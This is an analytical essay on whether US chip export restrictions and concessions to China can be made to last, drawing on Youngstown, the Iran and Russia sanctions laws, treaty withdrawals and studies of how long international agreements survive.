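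Exporters of banned chips might be more careful than companies covered by the TikTok law, which provided only for money penalties. The Export Control Reform Act makes willful violations a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A company that shipped Blackwell chips to China in late 2028 could face charges until late 2033. A president could remove that danger with a pardon, but executives would have to trust him to grant it.

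The president could also have the Commerce Department issue a license that the law forbids. An exporter would feel much safer with a signed license than with a promise of non-enforcement. But officials would have to sign a document that plainly violated the statute, and some might refuse. They are more likely to refuse if Congress writes a flat ban with numerical thresholds, because they then can't claim that a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 is unrestricted.

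### Payments for chip licenses

The executive seems to have worked around a flat ban in the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1756(c) forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. In August 2025, when the administration let H20 sales resume, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive had negotiated a lower share.

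The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Congress may charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses a harbor. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same defect, since reviewing an application for an expensive chip costs the department no more than reviewing one for a cheap chip.

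The best defense of the arrangement is that the companies agreed to it and would pay on completed sales rather than on applications. That defense depends on a narrow reading of "in connection with", because the companies agreed to pay to get the licenses. The administration did not offer this defense at the time. The White House press secretary said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it.

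For the H200, the administration used an import tariff, which was a better legal form than an export fee. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, but the Commerce Department's January rule required a US laboratory to test them before they went to China. The chips therefore entered the United States as imports, and the government could collect its share through the tariff.

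Khawam reports that critics question the legality of this tariff too. Their argument is reasonable, since the government required the detour through the United States and then taxed it, and it is hard to see how imports that leave again for China threaten national security. But section 232 gives presidents wide discretion, and the Supreme Court's 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different law. No court appears to have ruled on either payment.

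Nvidia would have standing to sue over a charge it had to pay, but it needs the same officials to approve its licenses. Nobody else has as clear an injury. The ban on fees has no waiver or end date, but it has done little because the government wanted the money and the companies wanted the sales.

### The Youngstown categories

A president who openly defies a statute usually argues that the Constitution gives him the decision. Courts test such claims with a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was illegal.

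Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became more influential than the Court's own. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorized the act, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has been silent, the president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority.
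- When Congress has forbidden the act, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power exclusively, so that Congress could not legislate on the matter at all.

President Trump now licenses H200 sales under authority Congress gave him in the Export Control Reform Act. If Congress banned Blackwell sales to China and he licensed them anyway, his legal position would go from the strongest to the weakest.

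Barack Obama was the first president to win a foreign affairs case in the Supreme Court from that weakest position, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A 2002 law let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused because presidents had avoided taking a position on who was sovereign over the city. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there in 2002, sued on his behalf and lost. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict his own position in a passport.

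Rozenshtein stresses that the decision was narrow. The Court limited it to the recognition of foreign governments, said it was not questioning Congress's "substantial powers" over foreign affairs, and did not accept that the president alone decides foreign policy. The decision offers little help to a president who wants to allow chip sales, because granting an export license does not involve recognizing a government.

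### Open Skies and NATO

The executive has claimed more power over treaties. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members, including the United States and Russia, fly unarmed planes over each other's territory to check on military forces. In the defense bill for fiscal 2020, Congress required the secretaries of defense and state to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal. Trump signed the bill in December 2019. On 22 May 2020, his administration gave the other members notice without waiting the 120 days.

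The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, defended this in an opinion that September. It concluded that the 120-day requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. In the office's view, that power includes deciding when to leave a treaty.

The delay would have given Joe Biden the chance to cancel the withdrawal. The treaty itself required six months' notice, so the United States left on 22 November 2020. If the administration had notified Congress on 22 May and then waited, it could have given notice under the treaty on 19 September, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, after Biden became president. As it was, he would have had to rejoin the treaty, and in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not.

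Congress went further in the defense bill for fiscal 2024, which Biden signed in December 2023. It forbids the president to take the United States out of NATO, and bars spending on a withdrawal, without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio sponsored the measure, and Rubio, as secretary of state, would now be the official most likely to handle a notice of withdrawal. If a 120-day wait was unconstitutional, as the Office of Legal Counsel concluded, the case against a ban on leaving is even stronger. A court might disagree, because the Senate had a part in making the treaty and Congress controls the money, but it could rule on the question only if a plaintiff had standing.

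### Signing statements

When presidents sign a bill, they often object to parts of it in a signing statement. The statement doesn't change the law, but presidents use it to explain how they want officials to apply the law. George W. Bush objected to the passport provision this way in 2002, and the Supreme Court agreed with him thirteen years later.

Presidents attach many of these statements to the annual defense bill because they are rarely willing to veto it. In each of his four years, Biden objected that limits on moving detainees out of the American prison at Guantánamo Bay could violate the separation of powers, but his administration still sent Congress notices of transfers. Obama had made a similar objection in December 2013 and acted on it five months later, when he exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days'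 notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the Defense Department had broken the law, but nobody was penalized and the prisoners were not returned to Guantánamo.

Objections like these usually concern the command of troops, detainees, secret information or diplomacy. Presidents of both parties have also treated orders to negotiate with foreign governments as advisory. If Trump signs the fiscal 2027 defense bill with the chip measures in it, the MATCH Act's instruction to negotiate with allies would be the easiest provision to object to in a signing statement. A ban on licensing chips would be harder to dismiss this way.

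### Whether a chip ban stands on firmer ground

A law banning chip exports has much better constitutional support than a law limiting a president's power to leave a treaty. Presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated its power over foreign commerce to them. The Constitution does not mention leaving treaties, so Congress has to argue from the Senate's role in approving them, while presidents can point to their long practice of leaving treaties on their own.

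The contrast matters for how Congress writes a floor statute. Congress could bar the Commerce Department from licensing any chip above a certain TPP for a Chinese buyer, or it could bar the president from agreeing with China to any terms that allow such sales. The second version regulates what a president may say in a negotiation, so the Justice Department would probably call it unconstitutional, as it did with the Open Skies notice. Under the first, the president could still say whatever he likes to Xi, but he could not carry out a promise to allow the sales.

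Firm constitutional ground won't be enough to ensure that a president enforces a chip ban. The TikTok law also regulated foreign commerce, and every judge who considered its constitutionality upheld it. Trump still set it aside for a year, on a foreign affairs theory that Bondi's department never had to defend in court while the suspensions lasted. A chip ban has some advantages over that law. A president would gain less popularity by ignoring it, because it does not take an app away from 170 million people, and exporters who violate it risk prison. But a president in the middle of a trade negotiation could make nearly the same argument about Blackwell chips that Bondi made about TikTok.

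### Canada's Kyoto law

A Canadian case shows that this problem also arises in parliamentary systems. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, Canada had promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008 to 2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level. Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which took office in 2006, considered the target unrealistic. But it held only a minority of seats, and in June 2007 the opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act over its objections. The Act required the environment minister to publish a plan each year to ensure that Canada met the target.

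The government published a plan that August predicting that Canada would miss the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, took the government to court. In 2008 the Federal Court dismissed the case, holding that the Act left it to Parliament and the public, not judges, to decide whether a plan was good enough. The judge suggested, however, that a court might step in if the minister produced no plan at all. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

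Together, the opposition parties could have voted the government out of office, a power Congress lacks, but they did not do so over Kyoto. Harper won a majority in May 2011, announced in December that Canada would leave the protocol, and repealed the Act in June 2012 as part of a long budget bill.

The Canadian court distinguished between whether a plan has been produced, which a judge can check, and whether it is adequate, which a judge would have to evaluate as policy. The April text of AI OVERWATCH contains duties of both kinds. A court could easily determine whether the Commerce Department has licensed a chip with a TPP above 21,000, if there were a plaintiff. The bill also requires a national strategy for staying ahead of China in AI, and an administration could satisfy that requirement with almost any document it called a national strategy.

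## Laws that guard restrictions and laws that guard concessions

A permanent ban on Blackwell sales would not help a Chinese company that had ordered H200s. A president could approve or refuse every H200 license and comply with the ban either way.

A floor statute stops the executive from loosening a restriction but not from tightening it. Suppose the Commerce Department refuses to license any chip for China above a certain total processing performance (TPP). If Congress forbids any cutoff above 21,000, the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, stays out of China under every president. But one president could set the cutoff at 16,000, which would allow sales of the H200 (TPP 15,832), and the next could block them by lowering it to 4,000. To protect H200 sales, Congress would have to add a ceiling, a law that sets the strictest terms the executive may apply. Here it would forbid any cutoff below 16,000.

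### Four promises

The table assumes that each promise rests on executive action until Congress passes the law in the last column.

| Promise | Can a new president break it alone? | Can a new Congress break it alone? | What law would stop the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a restriction, such as the refusal to sell Blackwell chips | Yes, by granting licenses | Only with two thirds of each chamber | A floor statute with no waiver |
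| Lift a restriction, such as the old presumption against H200 sales | Yes, by refusing licenses | With two thirds of each chamber, or by inaction if the promise needs a new law | A law that requires the licenses or abolishes the need for them |
| Refrain from new restrictions, such as a revived Affiliates Rule | Yes, by publishing a rule | Only with two thirds of each chamber | A ceiling that removes the power to impose them |
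| Admit inspectors to American data centers | Yes, by refusing them visas | With two thirds of each chamber, or by withholding money for the visits | A law that obliges agencies and companies to admit them |

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Senatul SUA blochează încercarea de a opri războiul lui Trump cu Iranul*. With Trump in office for two more years, they could add chip restrictions only with his signature or over his veto. Keeping a restriction that is already in law is easier. If a president promises to end it, a majority in either chamber can block the repeal by never voting on it.

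Beijing gains nothing from an American promise to keep banning chip exports. It might value a restriction on American companies, such as a limit on military uses of AI, and a floor statute could keep such a restriction in force. But the concessions China got in the trade truce (lower tariffs and a suspended export rule) belong in the second and third rows.

### The Iran deal of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to scale back its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a non-binding arrangement among Iran, the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Congress had written many of the American sanctions into law, but those laws let the president waive the sanctions, so Barack Obama could stop applying them without a repeal. Under the deal, the administration in office in October 2023 would ask Congress to end them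 permanently.

Two months before the deal, Congress had passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days and then wait 30 days before easing statutory sanctions. The wait was 60 days if the agreement arrived between 10 July and 7 September, the same dates used in the April text of AI OVERWATCH. Congress could block the relief by passing a joint resolution of disapproval in that time. The president could veto the resolution but would then have to wait ten more days, according to Steptoe's *President Obama Signs Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*.

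According to the summary in LegiScan's *US SB615*, the Act let the agreement begin without a vote in Congress, although Congress insisted that only it could permanently end sanctions it had imposed.

Obama submitted the deal on 19 July. In September, Senate Democrats filibustered a resolution of disapproval, and the Republican majority failed three times to get the 60 votes needed to end debate. The first vote was 58 to 42 and the next two were 56 to 42. The House rejected a bill to approve the deal by 269 to 162. Sanctions relief began in January 2016 even though majorities in both chambers opposed the deal.

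The Act continued to favor sanctions after the relief began. Every 90 days the president had to certify that Iran was complying and that the relief was still justified. If he didn't, Congress could restore the sanctions through a fast procedure that a Senate minority could not block. Congress had no matching procedure for keeping the relief.

Trump made the certification twice in 2017 and refused in October. Congress could then have used the fast procedure but chose not to. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal anyway and began restoring the sanctions, although PolitiFact notes that his own State Department had reported that Iran was in compliance. He did not need a vote to do this, so the 42 senators who had allowed the concession to start had no way to make it continue.

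### Iran's demand for a guarantee

Joe Biden wanted to revive the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. By June a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry was insisting that "The US must give a guarantee" that it would not leave again, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran wants guarantee US will not leave nuclear deal again* (2021). The Arms Control Association counted this among Iran's most difficult demands.

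Iranian politicians suggested several forms for the guarantee. In February 2022 the foreign minister proposed that Congress make a "political statement" of its commitment (ISNA's *Iran calls for US 'political statement' on commitment to nuclear deal*, 2022). That April, 250 members of Iran's parliament issued a statement seeking a stronger commitment from the United States, "legal guarantees, approved by its Congress" (quoted in The Media Line's *Some New Iranian Demands to Renew Nuclear Deal Are Not Possible*). By August, Iranian negotiators were seeking compensation if a later president withdrew, according to reports cited by The Washington Times (2022).

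The Biden administration replied that it could not legally bind later presidents, according to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to end them. *Is the Iran Nuclear Deal Dead Without a U.S. Guarantee?*, published in The National Interest, quotes the administration's envoy, Robert Malley, as saying, "There is no such thing as a guarantee." It also quotes a senator who called it a "100% certainty" that any future Republican president would tear up the deal. Iran's president repeated the demand for a guarantee in September 2022, and the talks failed.

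Biden's answer was correct about his own powers but left out what Congress could do. Congress could have given Iran a good deal of protection by repealing the statutory sanctions and limiting the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block trade with a country after declaring an emergency. Without that limit, the next president could have used the act to impose much the same sanctions again. The obstacle was a lack of votes, since such a bill would have needed 60 in the Senate and only 42 senators had supported the deal in 2015.

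A political statement by Congress would have been easier to pass but much less effective. According to Mediafax, both chambers approved a measure in 2026 to limit Trump's war against Iran, and his administration ignored it, arguing that it had no legal force.

### The 2026 memorandum

Trump then negotiated with Iran himself. Talks began in April 2025 and ended two months later when Israel attacked Iran. Another round in February 2026 ended when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president signed a 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

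Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) shows that the memorandum contained three of the four kinds of promise in the table. The United States would end all sanctions on a schedule to be agreed in a final deal, and impose no new ones in the meantime. Iran would accept international supervision while it diluted its enriched uranium. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to settle the rest.

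This time Iran got some of its benefits early instead of a guarantee from Congress. Washington had to start lifting its naval blockade and issuing waivers for Iranian oil sales before the final talks could begin. The memorandum also promised that the UN Security Council would endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. Trump had left the 2015 deal even though the Council had endorsed it.

The texts of the memorandum differ on when Iran would receive its frozen money. In the Axios transcript, the United States makes the funds available "upon the implementation of the MOU". In Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a full stop comes before those words, so they apply only to talks on how to release the money. American officials told reporters that the release would depend on Iran's conduct, while Iranian officials claimed that Iran would get the funds immediately. Congress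 would have had to settle what the concession was before it could protect it by law.

The Treasury issued the oil waiver, a license that permitted Iranian oil sales for two months, on 21 June and revoked it 16 days later, on 7 July, according to The National Law Review's *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026). By then fighting had resumed, and Washington blamed Iran for attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American officials had said from the start that the relief was "performance-based" and that they could withdraw it at any time (JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*). The same president made and ended the concession, so a rule that applied only to his successors would not have helped Iran.

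The 2015 review law could also have made the license illegal. Senators of both parties agreed that any final nuclear deal had to go to Congress, and Trump said he liked the idea, according to Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite*. Some Democrats argued that the law already covered the June memorandum. If so, the license was illegal, because the Treasury issued it four days after the signing, while the law barred the president from easing statutory sanctions. The administration could answer that the memorandum left the main nuclear questions for later. The talks were deadlocked by December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), so no final deal had tested the law.

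Meanwhile, the Treasury kept tightening sanctions. In August and September it suspended several older licenses, including ones for academic exchanges and aviation safety, according to Libnanews' *Sanktionen gegen Iran* (2026). The 2015 law does not require the president to consult Congress about any of this.

By late 2026 the United States and Iran were each asking the other for guarantees. Washington wanted a written assurance that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement was "if it is violated two months later and war resumes" (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). Iran's main fear had shifted from the next president in 2021 to another attack by the current one, which a sanctions law would not address.

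### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

Congress went further with Russia. In 2017, worried that Trump would ease sanctions to please Moscow, it passed a law that put several of Obama's sanctions orders into statute. Section 216 of that law requires the president to report to Congress and wait at least 30 days before he lifts major sanctions on Russia or grants a license that significantly changes American policy. The law passed by 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. Trump signed it but complained that parts of it were unconstitutional.

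The first serious test concerned Rusal, the largest aluminum producer outside China. In April 2018 the Treasury had sanctioned the oligarch Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal. Deripaska then agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company to below half, and on 19 December the administration told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on Rusal and two related companies. According to Treanor's *Senate Rejects Resolution to Block the Lifting of Sanctions against Russian Companies*, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin argued that the department had sanctioned the companies because of their owner, not their own conduct.

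Democrats introduced resolutions of disapproval. On 16 January 2019, 57 senators, including 11 Republicans, voted to end debate and 42 voted against, so the Senate resolution failed (Reuters' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska*, 2019). The next day the House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, with 136 Republicans in favor, according to PBS's *House votes overwhelmingly to maintain Russian sanctions* (2019). Across the two chambers, 419 members had voted against the administration and 95 with it:

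362 + 57 = 419

53 + 42 = 95

The Treasury lifted the sanctions ten days later. The House margin probably overstates the opposition. Bloomberg's *Republicans Go Against Trump to Back Bid to Keep Deripaska Sanctions* (2019) pointed out that Republicans there could vote against easing sanctions knowing that the Senate had already settled the matter. Three more votes in the Senate would have achieved little by themselves, because Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

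Section 216 therefore gives weak protection even to the restrictions it was designed to guard. It is even weaker than arms sales review in one respect, because it left the Senate's 60-vote requirement in place.

In later negotiations, the law mainly adds delay and publicity. In November 2025 an American plan for ending the war in Ukraine offered to lift sanctions on Russia in stages. Under section 216, the president would have to report each major step to Congress and then wait, which would give members time to attack the terms. After Rusal, Russian negotiators had reason to think that Trump could get through such a review, but they had no reason to think the relief would last. In October the Treasury had sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, and section 216 did not require it to notify Congress beforehand.

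If Congress copied this law for chips, the new law would slow a president who wanted to allow more chip sales to China but would not restrain one who wanted to allow fewer. China would have to wait a month for a concession that the same president could cancel within hours.

### Permanent trade status

The best-known American law that protects a concession to a rival is the one that gave China permanent normal trade status. In 2000 the House voted 237 to 197 and the Senate 83 to 15 to end the annual waivers that the status had depended on, and since January 2002 no president has been able to withdraw it alone. In January 2025, when Trump became interested in ending it, he told officials to study legislative proposals.

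The law has protected China's normal trade status much better than the low tariffs that came with it. Congress left presidents every other power to raise tariffs and added a special safeguard, available until 2013, against surges of Chinese imports. Obama used it in 2009 to put a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tires. In 2018 and 2019 Trump used section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair trade practices, to impose tariffs of up to 25 percent on about two thirds of Chinese imports. The average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3 percent to about 19 percent in two years, even though China kept its normal trade status throughout.

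Congress can also take such a status back. It gave Russia permanent normal trade status in December 2012 and revoked it in April 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The House voted 420 to 3 for the revocation, and the Senate voted 100 to 0.

### Ceilings on sanctions and export controls

Some laws more directly limit the president's power to impose restrictions. The Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 generally forbids new unilateral sanctions on food and medicine unless the president reports the plan to Congress 60 days ahead and Congress approves it by joint resolution. Such a sanction then expires after two years unless Congress renews it. This reverses the usual procedure for arms sales, which can go ahead if Congress does nothing. The same law contains the ban on licensing tourism in Cuba, so it limits the president's power to loosen restrictions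 as well as to impose them.

Courts have also upheld a second limit on a president's power to restrict trade. The Berman amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, bars the president from using emergency powers to ban trade in books, films and other informational materials. Trump used those powers in August 2020 to order a ban on TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the ban before the end of the year, partly because the amendment protects the videos that users share on the app. Three people who made their living on TikTok brought one of the cases.

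Almost nobody had standing to sue when Trump declined to enforce the 2024 TikTok ban, because the harm fell on the public. But when he had earlier exceeded the 1988 amendment's limit on the president's power to impose restrictions, the people he restricted had suffered a specific loss and could sue immediately. Courts can therefore enforce a limit on restrictions more easily than a requirement to impose them, at least when the law allows judicial review. The 1988 amendment bound only the president, however, so Congress could still pass the 2024 ban.

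Congress has also protected sales that companies had already agreed to make. In 1982 President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, which forced some of them to break signed contracts. A 1985 law stopped presidents from using foreign policy controls to block exports already under contract, unless the president certified that a breach of the peace threatened American strategic interests. Congress repealed that law in 2018 through the Export Control Reform Act.

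None of these three ceilings protects sales of AI chips. The food and medicine law does not protect items on the export control lists, the Berman amendment does not protect materials controlled for national security, and the 1985 contract rule did not apply to national security controls. Congress has been willing to guarantee sales of wheat and films to adversaries, but it has kept the executive free to stop sales of technology with military uses, which includes AI chips.

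### What a ceiling for chips would need

A ceiling on chip restrictions would have the same constitutional support as a ban on chip exports. A president might claim that he must be free to stop a dangerous shipment to an adversary, but under the *Youngstown* framework that claim would be weakest against a clear statute.

A law that guards a concession would be harder to draft than one that guards a restriction. A law that merely exempted chips below a TPP of 16,000 from licensing would leave the Commerce Department free to add every large Chinese buyer to the Entity List. If Congress prohibited that, the president could declare an emergency and block the sales under the emergency powers law, or raise the 25 percent tariff on the H200 until nobody would buy it. The law would have to limit each of these powers by name. It would also have to remove the exemption that keeps most export licensing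 decisions out of ordinary court review, because otherwise Nvidia could not easily challenge a refusal.

No Congress would pass such a law without an escape clause, and doing so would be unwise, because China might pass the chips to its military or attack Taiwan. If the president alone decided whether either had happened, the ceiling would be little stronger than his own promise. Congress could instead let him stop shipments for 90 days and require a joint resolution to extend the ban, as the 2000 law does for food and medicine. After the 90 days, 41 senators could protect the concession by refusing to end debate. A new president could still interrupt shipments for three months, but he could not stop them permanently on his own.

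A ceiling on how strict export controls can be would probably not last as long as a floor that sets minimum controls, even with the same legal protection. Repealing either takes the same number of votes, but members of Congress would find it much easier to defend a vote to sell China fewer chips than a vote to sell it better ones. The House committee vote of 42 to 2 to approve AI OVERWATCH suggests that members prefer to vote for restrictions.

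The most realistic way to pass a ceiling is to attach it to restrictions. Congress did this in 2000, when it opened food sales to Cuba and barred American tourists from going there, and again in 2012, when it gave Russia permanent trade status in the same law that sanctioned Russian officials for human rights abuses. A chip law could permanently ban sales above a TPP of 21,000 and guarantee sales below 4,800, leaving the range in between to the executive. China hawks might accept that bargain because the guaranteed chips would be old and slow. For the same reason, Beijing would concede very little in return for the guarantee. The H200, which Washington has offered, would fall in the middle range, where each new president could allow or ban sales.

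## Whether treaties and approved agreements last longer

Congress could vote directly on an agreement with China instead of passing a separate chip law. The Senate could approve it as an Article II treaty, or both chambers could approve it as a congressional-executive agreement. Either would take a president far more effort than the fact sheets and regulations behind the present truce. The extra effort makes sense only if such agreements last longer, and there is some evidence that treaties do.

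### A survival study of 7,966 agreements

Some legal scholars want the United States to stop using Article II treaties, because ordinary laws can approve nearly any agreement more easily. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) tested whether the country would lose anything by doing so. He followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force and a companion guide that records which ones have dropped off the list. He separated treaties from executive agreements using the Senate document number that the guide lists for each agreement sent to the Senate as a treaty.

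Only 5 percent were treaties. About a fifth of all the agreements had ended by 2012, after an average of 7.3 years. Most were still in force, so averaging their ages would have been misleading: an agreement from 2010 would look as if it had lasted only two years. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials that finish while many of the patients are still alive. The method estimates the risk that an agreement in force at the start of a year will end during it. In simplified form, the model is:

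yearly risk = baseline risk × e^β

The baseline is the risk for an executive agreement of the same age, and β measures how much the treaty form changes that risk, with a negative value meaning that treaties have a lower risk. The estimate of β was clearly negative in every version of the model, including those that controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, and the strength of the president's party in the Senate.

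One version split the agreements by how much support the president had in the Senate. When support was weak, β was −1.315:

e^(−1.315) = 0.27

Treaties made when Senate support was weak were about 27 percent as likely to end in a given year as comparable executive agreements. When support was strong, the figure was 31 percent. The difference fits the political scientist Lisa Martin's theory that presidents accept the trouble of a Senate vote only for promises they mean to keep, so a treaty signals commitment most clearly when the votes are hardest to get. But the difference is only four percentage points, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

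For a typical agreement from 1982, Nyarko's working paper puts the chance of a breakdown by 2012 at 50 percent for an executive agreement and 15 percent for a treaty. These figures are probably too high. The same paper also gives 40 and 14 percent, and the two pairs fit together if the first consists of cumulative hazards, which are yearly risks added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H):

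1 − e^(−0.50) = 0.39

1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.14

The better reading is that about 40 percent of executive agreements would have ended within thirty years, compared with about 14 percent of treaties, which is still a large gap.

### Which executive agreements end early

The official list doesn't distinguish agreements a president made alone from those Congress authorized. In older counts, sole executive agreements made up only 5 to 6 percent of the total. To check that they were not causing the gap, Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived tenth of the agreements were all sole executive agreements, excluded them, and found that treaties still lasted longer.

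The timing of Congress's consent seems to matter more than whether the agreement is a treaty. For most congressional-executive agreements, Congress gave the president general authority in advance, sometimes decades earlier, and never voted on the particular text. It has rarely voted on a finished agreement, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, points to a finding that agreements Congress approved after they were negotiated may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorized in advance tend to end sooner. The comparison is uncertain because Congress has approved so few finished agreements. If the finding holds, a president who wants a lasting agreement with China could get much of the benefit of a treaty from an ordinary law that approves the text.

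One of these few agreements was a 1985 agreement with China on civilian nuclear cooperation, which Congress approved by joint resolution that December. The resolution barred nuclear exports under the agreement until the president made certain certifications, and no president made them until Bill Clinton did in January 1998. The agreement ran for its full thirty years, through five presidencies, before a new one replaced it in 2015, but American companies could not sell China reactors under it for the first twelve years.

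### Whether a long life means a serious promise

The nuclear agreement would count as a success in a survival study, although it delivered little for over a decade. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects more broadly that governments often choose in advance when an agreement will end, and that Nyarko did not control for that choice.

Her examples include American food aid. Between the mid-1950s and 1967, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods, changing the goods and quantities each time. A survival study would record a series of short-lived agreements, even though the two governments cooperated throughout. The first START nuclear arms treaty raises the same problem. It expired on schedule in December 2009, and Nyarko's method treats that as a failure, though a successor was in force little more than a year later.

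A fixed term can also make a promise easier to keep. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producing countries. Brazil wanted to secure its large share, and African producers wanted to be able to claim more as their harvests grew. Both sides could accept the deal because they knew they would renegotiate it when its term ended. Brazil's quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the 1962 and 1983 agreements, yet the system lasted for about 25 years.

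Koremenos tested the idea on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which involved the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with matters where future conditions were hard to predict, such as commodity prices. She adds that some permanent treaties last because they require little. For example, the convention against racial discrimination arguably required less change from the United States than the coffee agreements did.

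Computing power is at least as unpredictable as coffee. A cap set in total processing performance (TPP) in 2026 could be far too loose or too tight by 2031, and a government stuck with an outdated permanent cap would have a good reason to leave. An AI agreement with a five-year term and a fixed date for renegotiation might therefore hold better than a permanent one. The present trade truce also has short terms, but unlike the coffee agreement, it doesn't legally bind either government even until the next deadline.

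Swaine notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the official list also doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Agreements that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades. The list is therefore a poor guide for a Chinese official who wants to know how often the United States breaks its agreements.

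He also doubts that foreign governments care much whether an agreement is a treaty. The usual evidence is three cases in which another country supposedly insisted on one. In the SALT II arms talks of the 1970s, the US Senate demanded a treaty, not the Soviet Union. In 2002 Russia asked for binding limits on nuclear weapons, but American senators wanted the treaty. Only the Philippines, in talks over American military bases, asked for the US Senate to consider the deal, which the Philippine Senate eventually rejected.

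### Whether presidents send the Senate easier agreements

Treaties might also outlast executive agreements because presidents use treaties for subjects where agreements last anyway. Extradition is the clearest case. Treaties make up 94 percent of extradition agreements but only 1 percent of defense agreements, and two countries that have agreed to hand over each other's fugitives seldom need to revise the terms.

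Nyarko controlled for subject matter by sorting the agreements into 38 subjects and comparing treaties with executive agreements on the same subject. The gap in how long they lasted hardly changed. He argues that selection could explain the remaining gap only if differences between agreements on the same subject mattered more than differences between subjects.

Some of the study's subject categories are very broad. Its defense category covers NATO and Open Skies as well as naval vessels and evacuations. An agreement to lend a ship ends when the ship is returned, while an alliance can continue indefinitely. A president would naturally take the alliance to the Senate and handle the ship by executive agreement. The study doesn't measure how long the parties meant each agreement to last, so this kind of selection could account for much of the gap between treaties and executive agreements. Putting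 a three-year chip deal into treaty form would not extend its term.

The data also end in 2012, before recent withdrawals. By 2019, as Cohen recounts, the Trump administration had announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, which Barack Obama had joined without a Senate vote, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988. The withdrawal from the nuclear treaty took effect in August 2019. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the UN's 1992 climate convention, another Senate-approved treaty. He moved to leave all three agreements, whether or not the Senate had approved them.

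### New leaders and broken promises

Studies of other countries give a more hopeful picture of democracies. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examined whether changes of leadership led states to break military alliances. In non-democracies, a broken alliance was more likely when the new leader relied on different groups in society for support. Such a change made little difference in democracies, perhaps because elected leaders need support from a wider range of voters and face more institutions that can resist a reversal.

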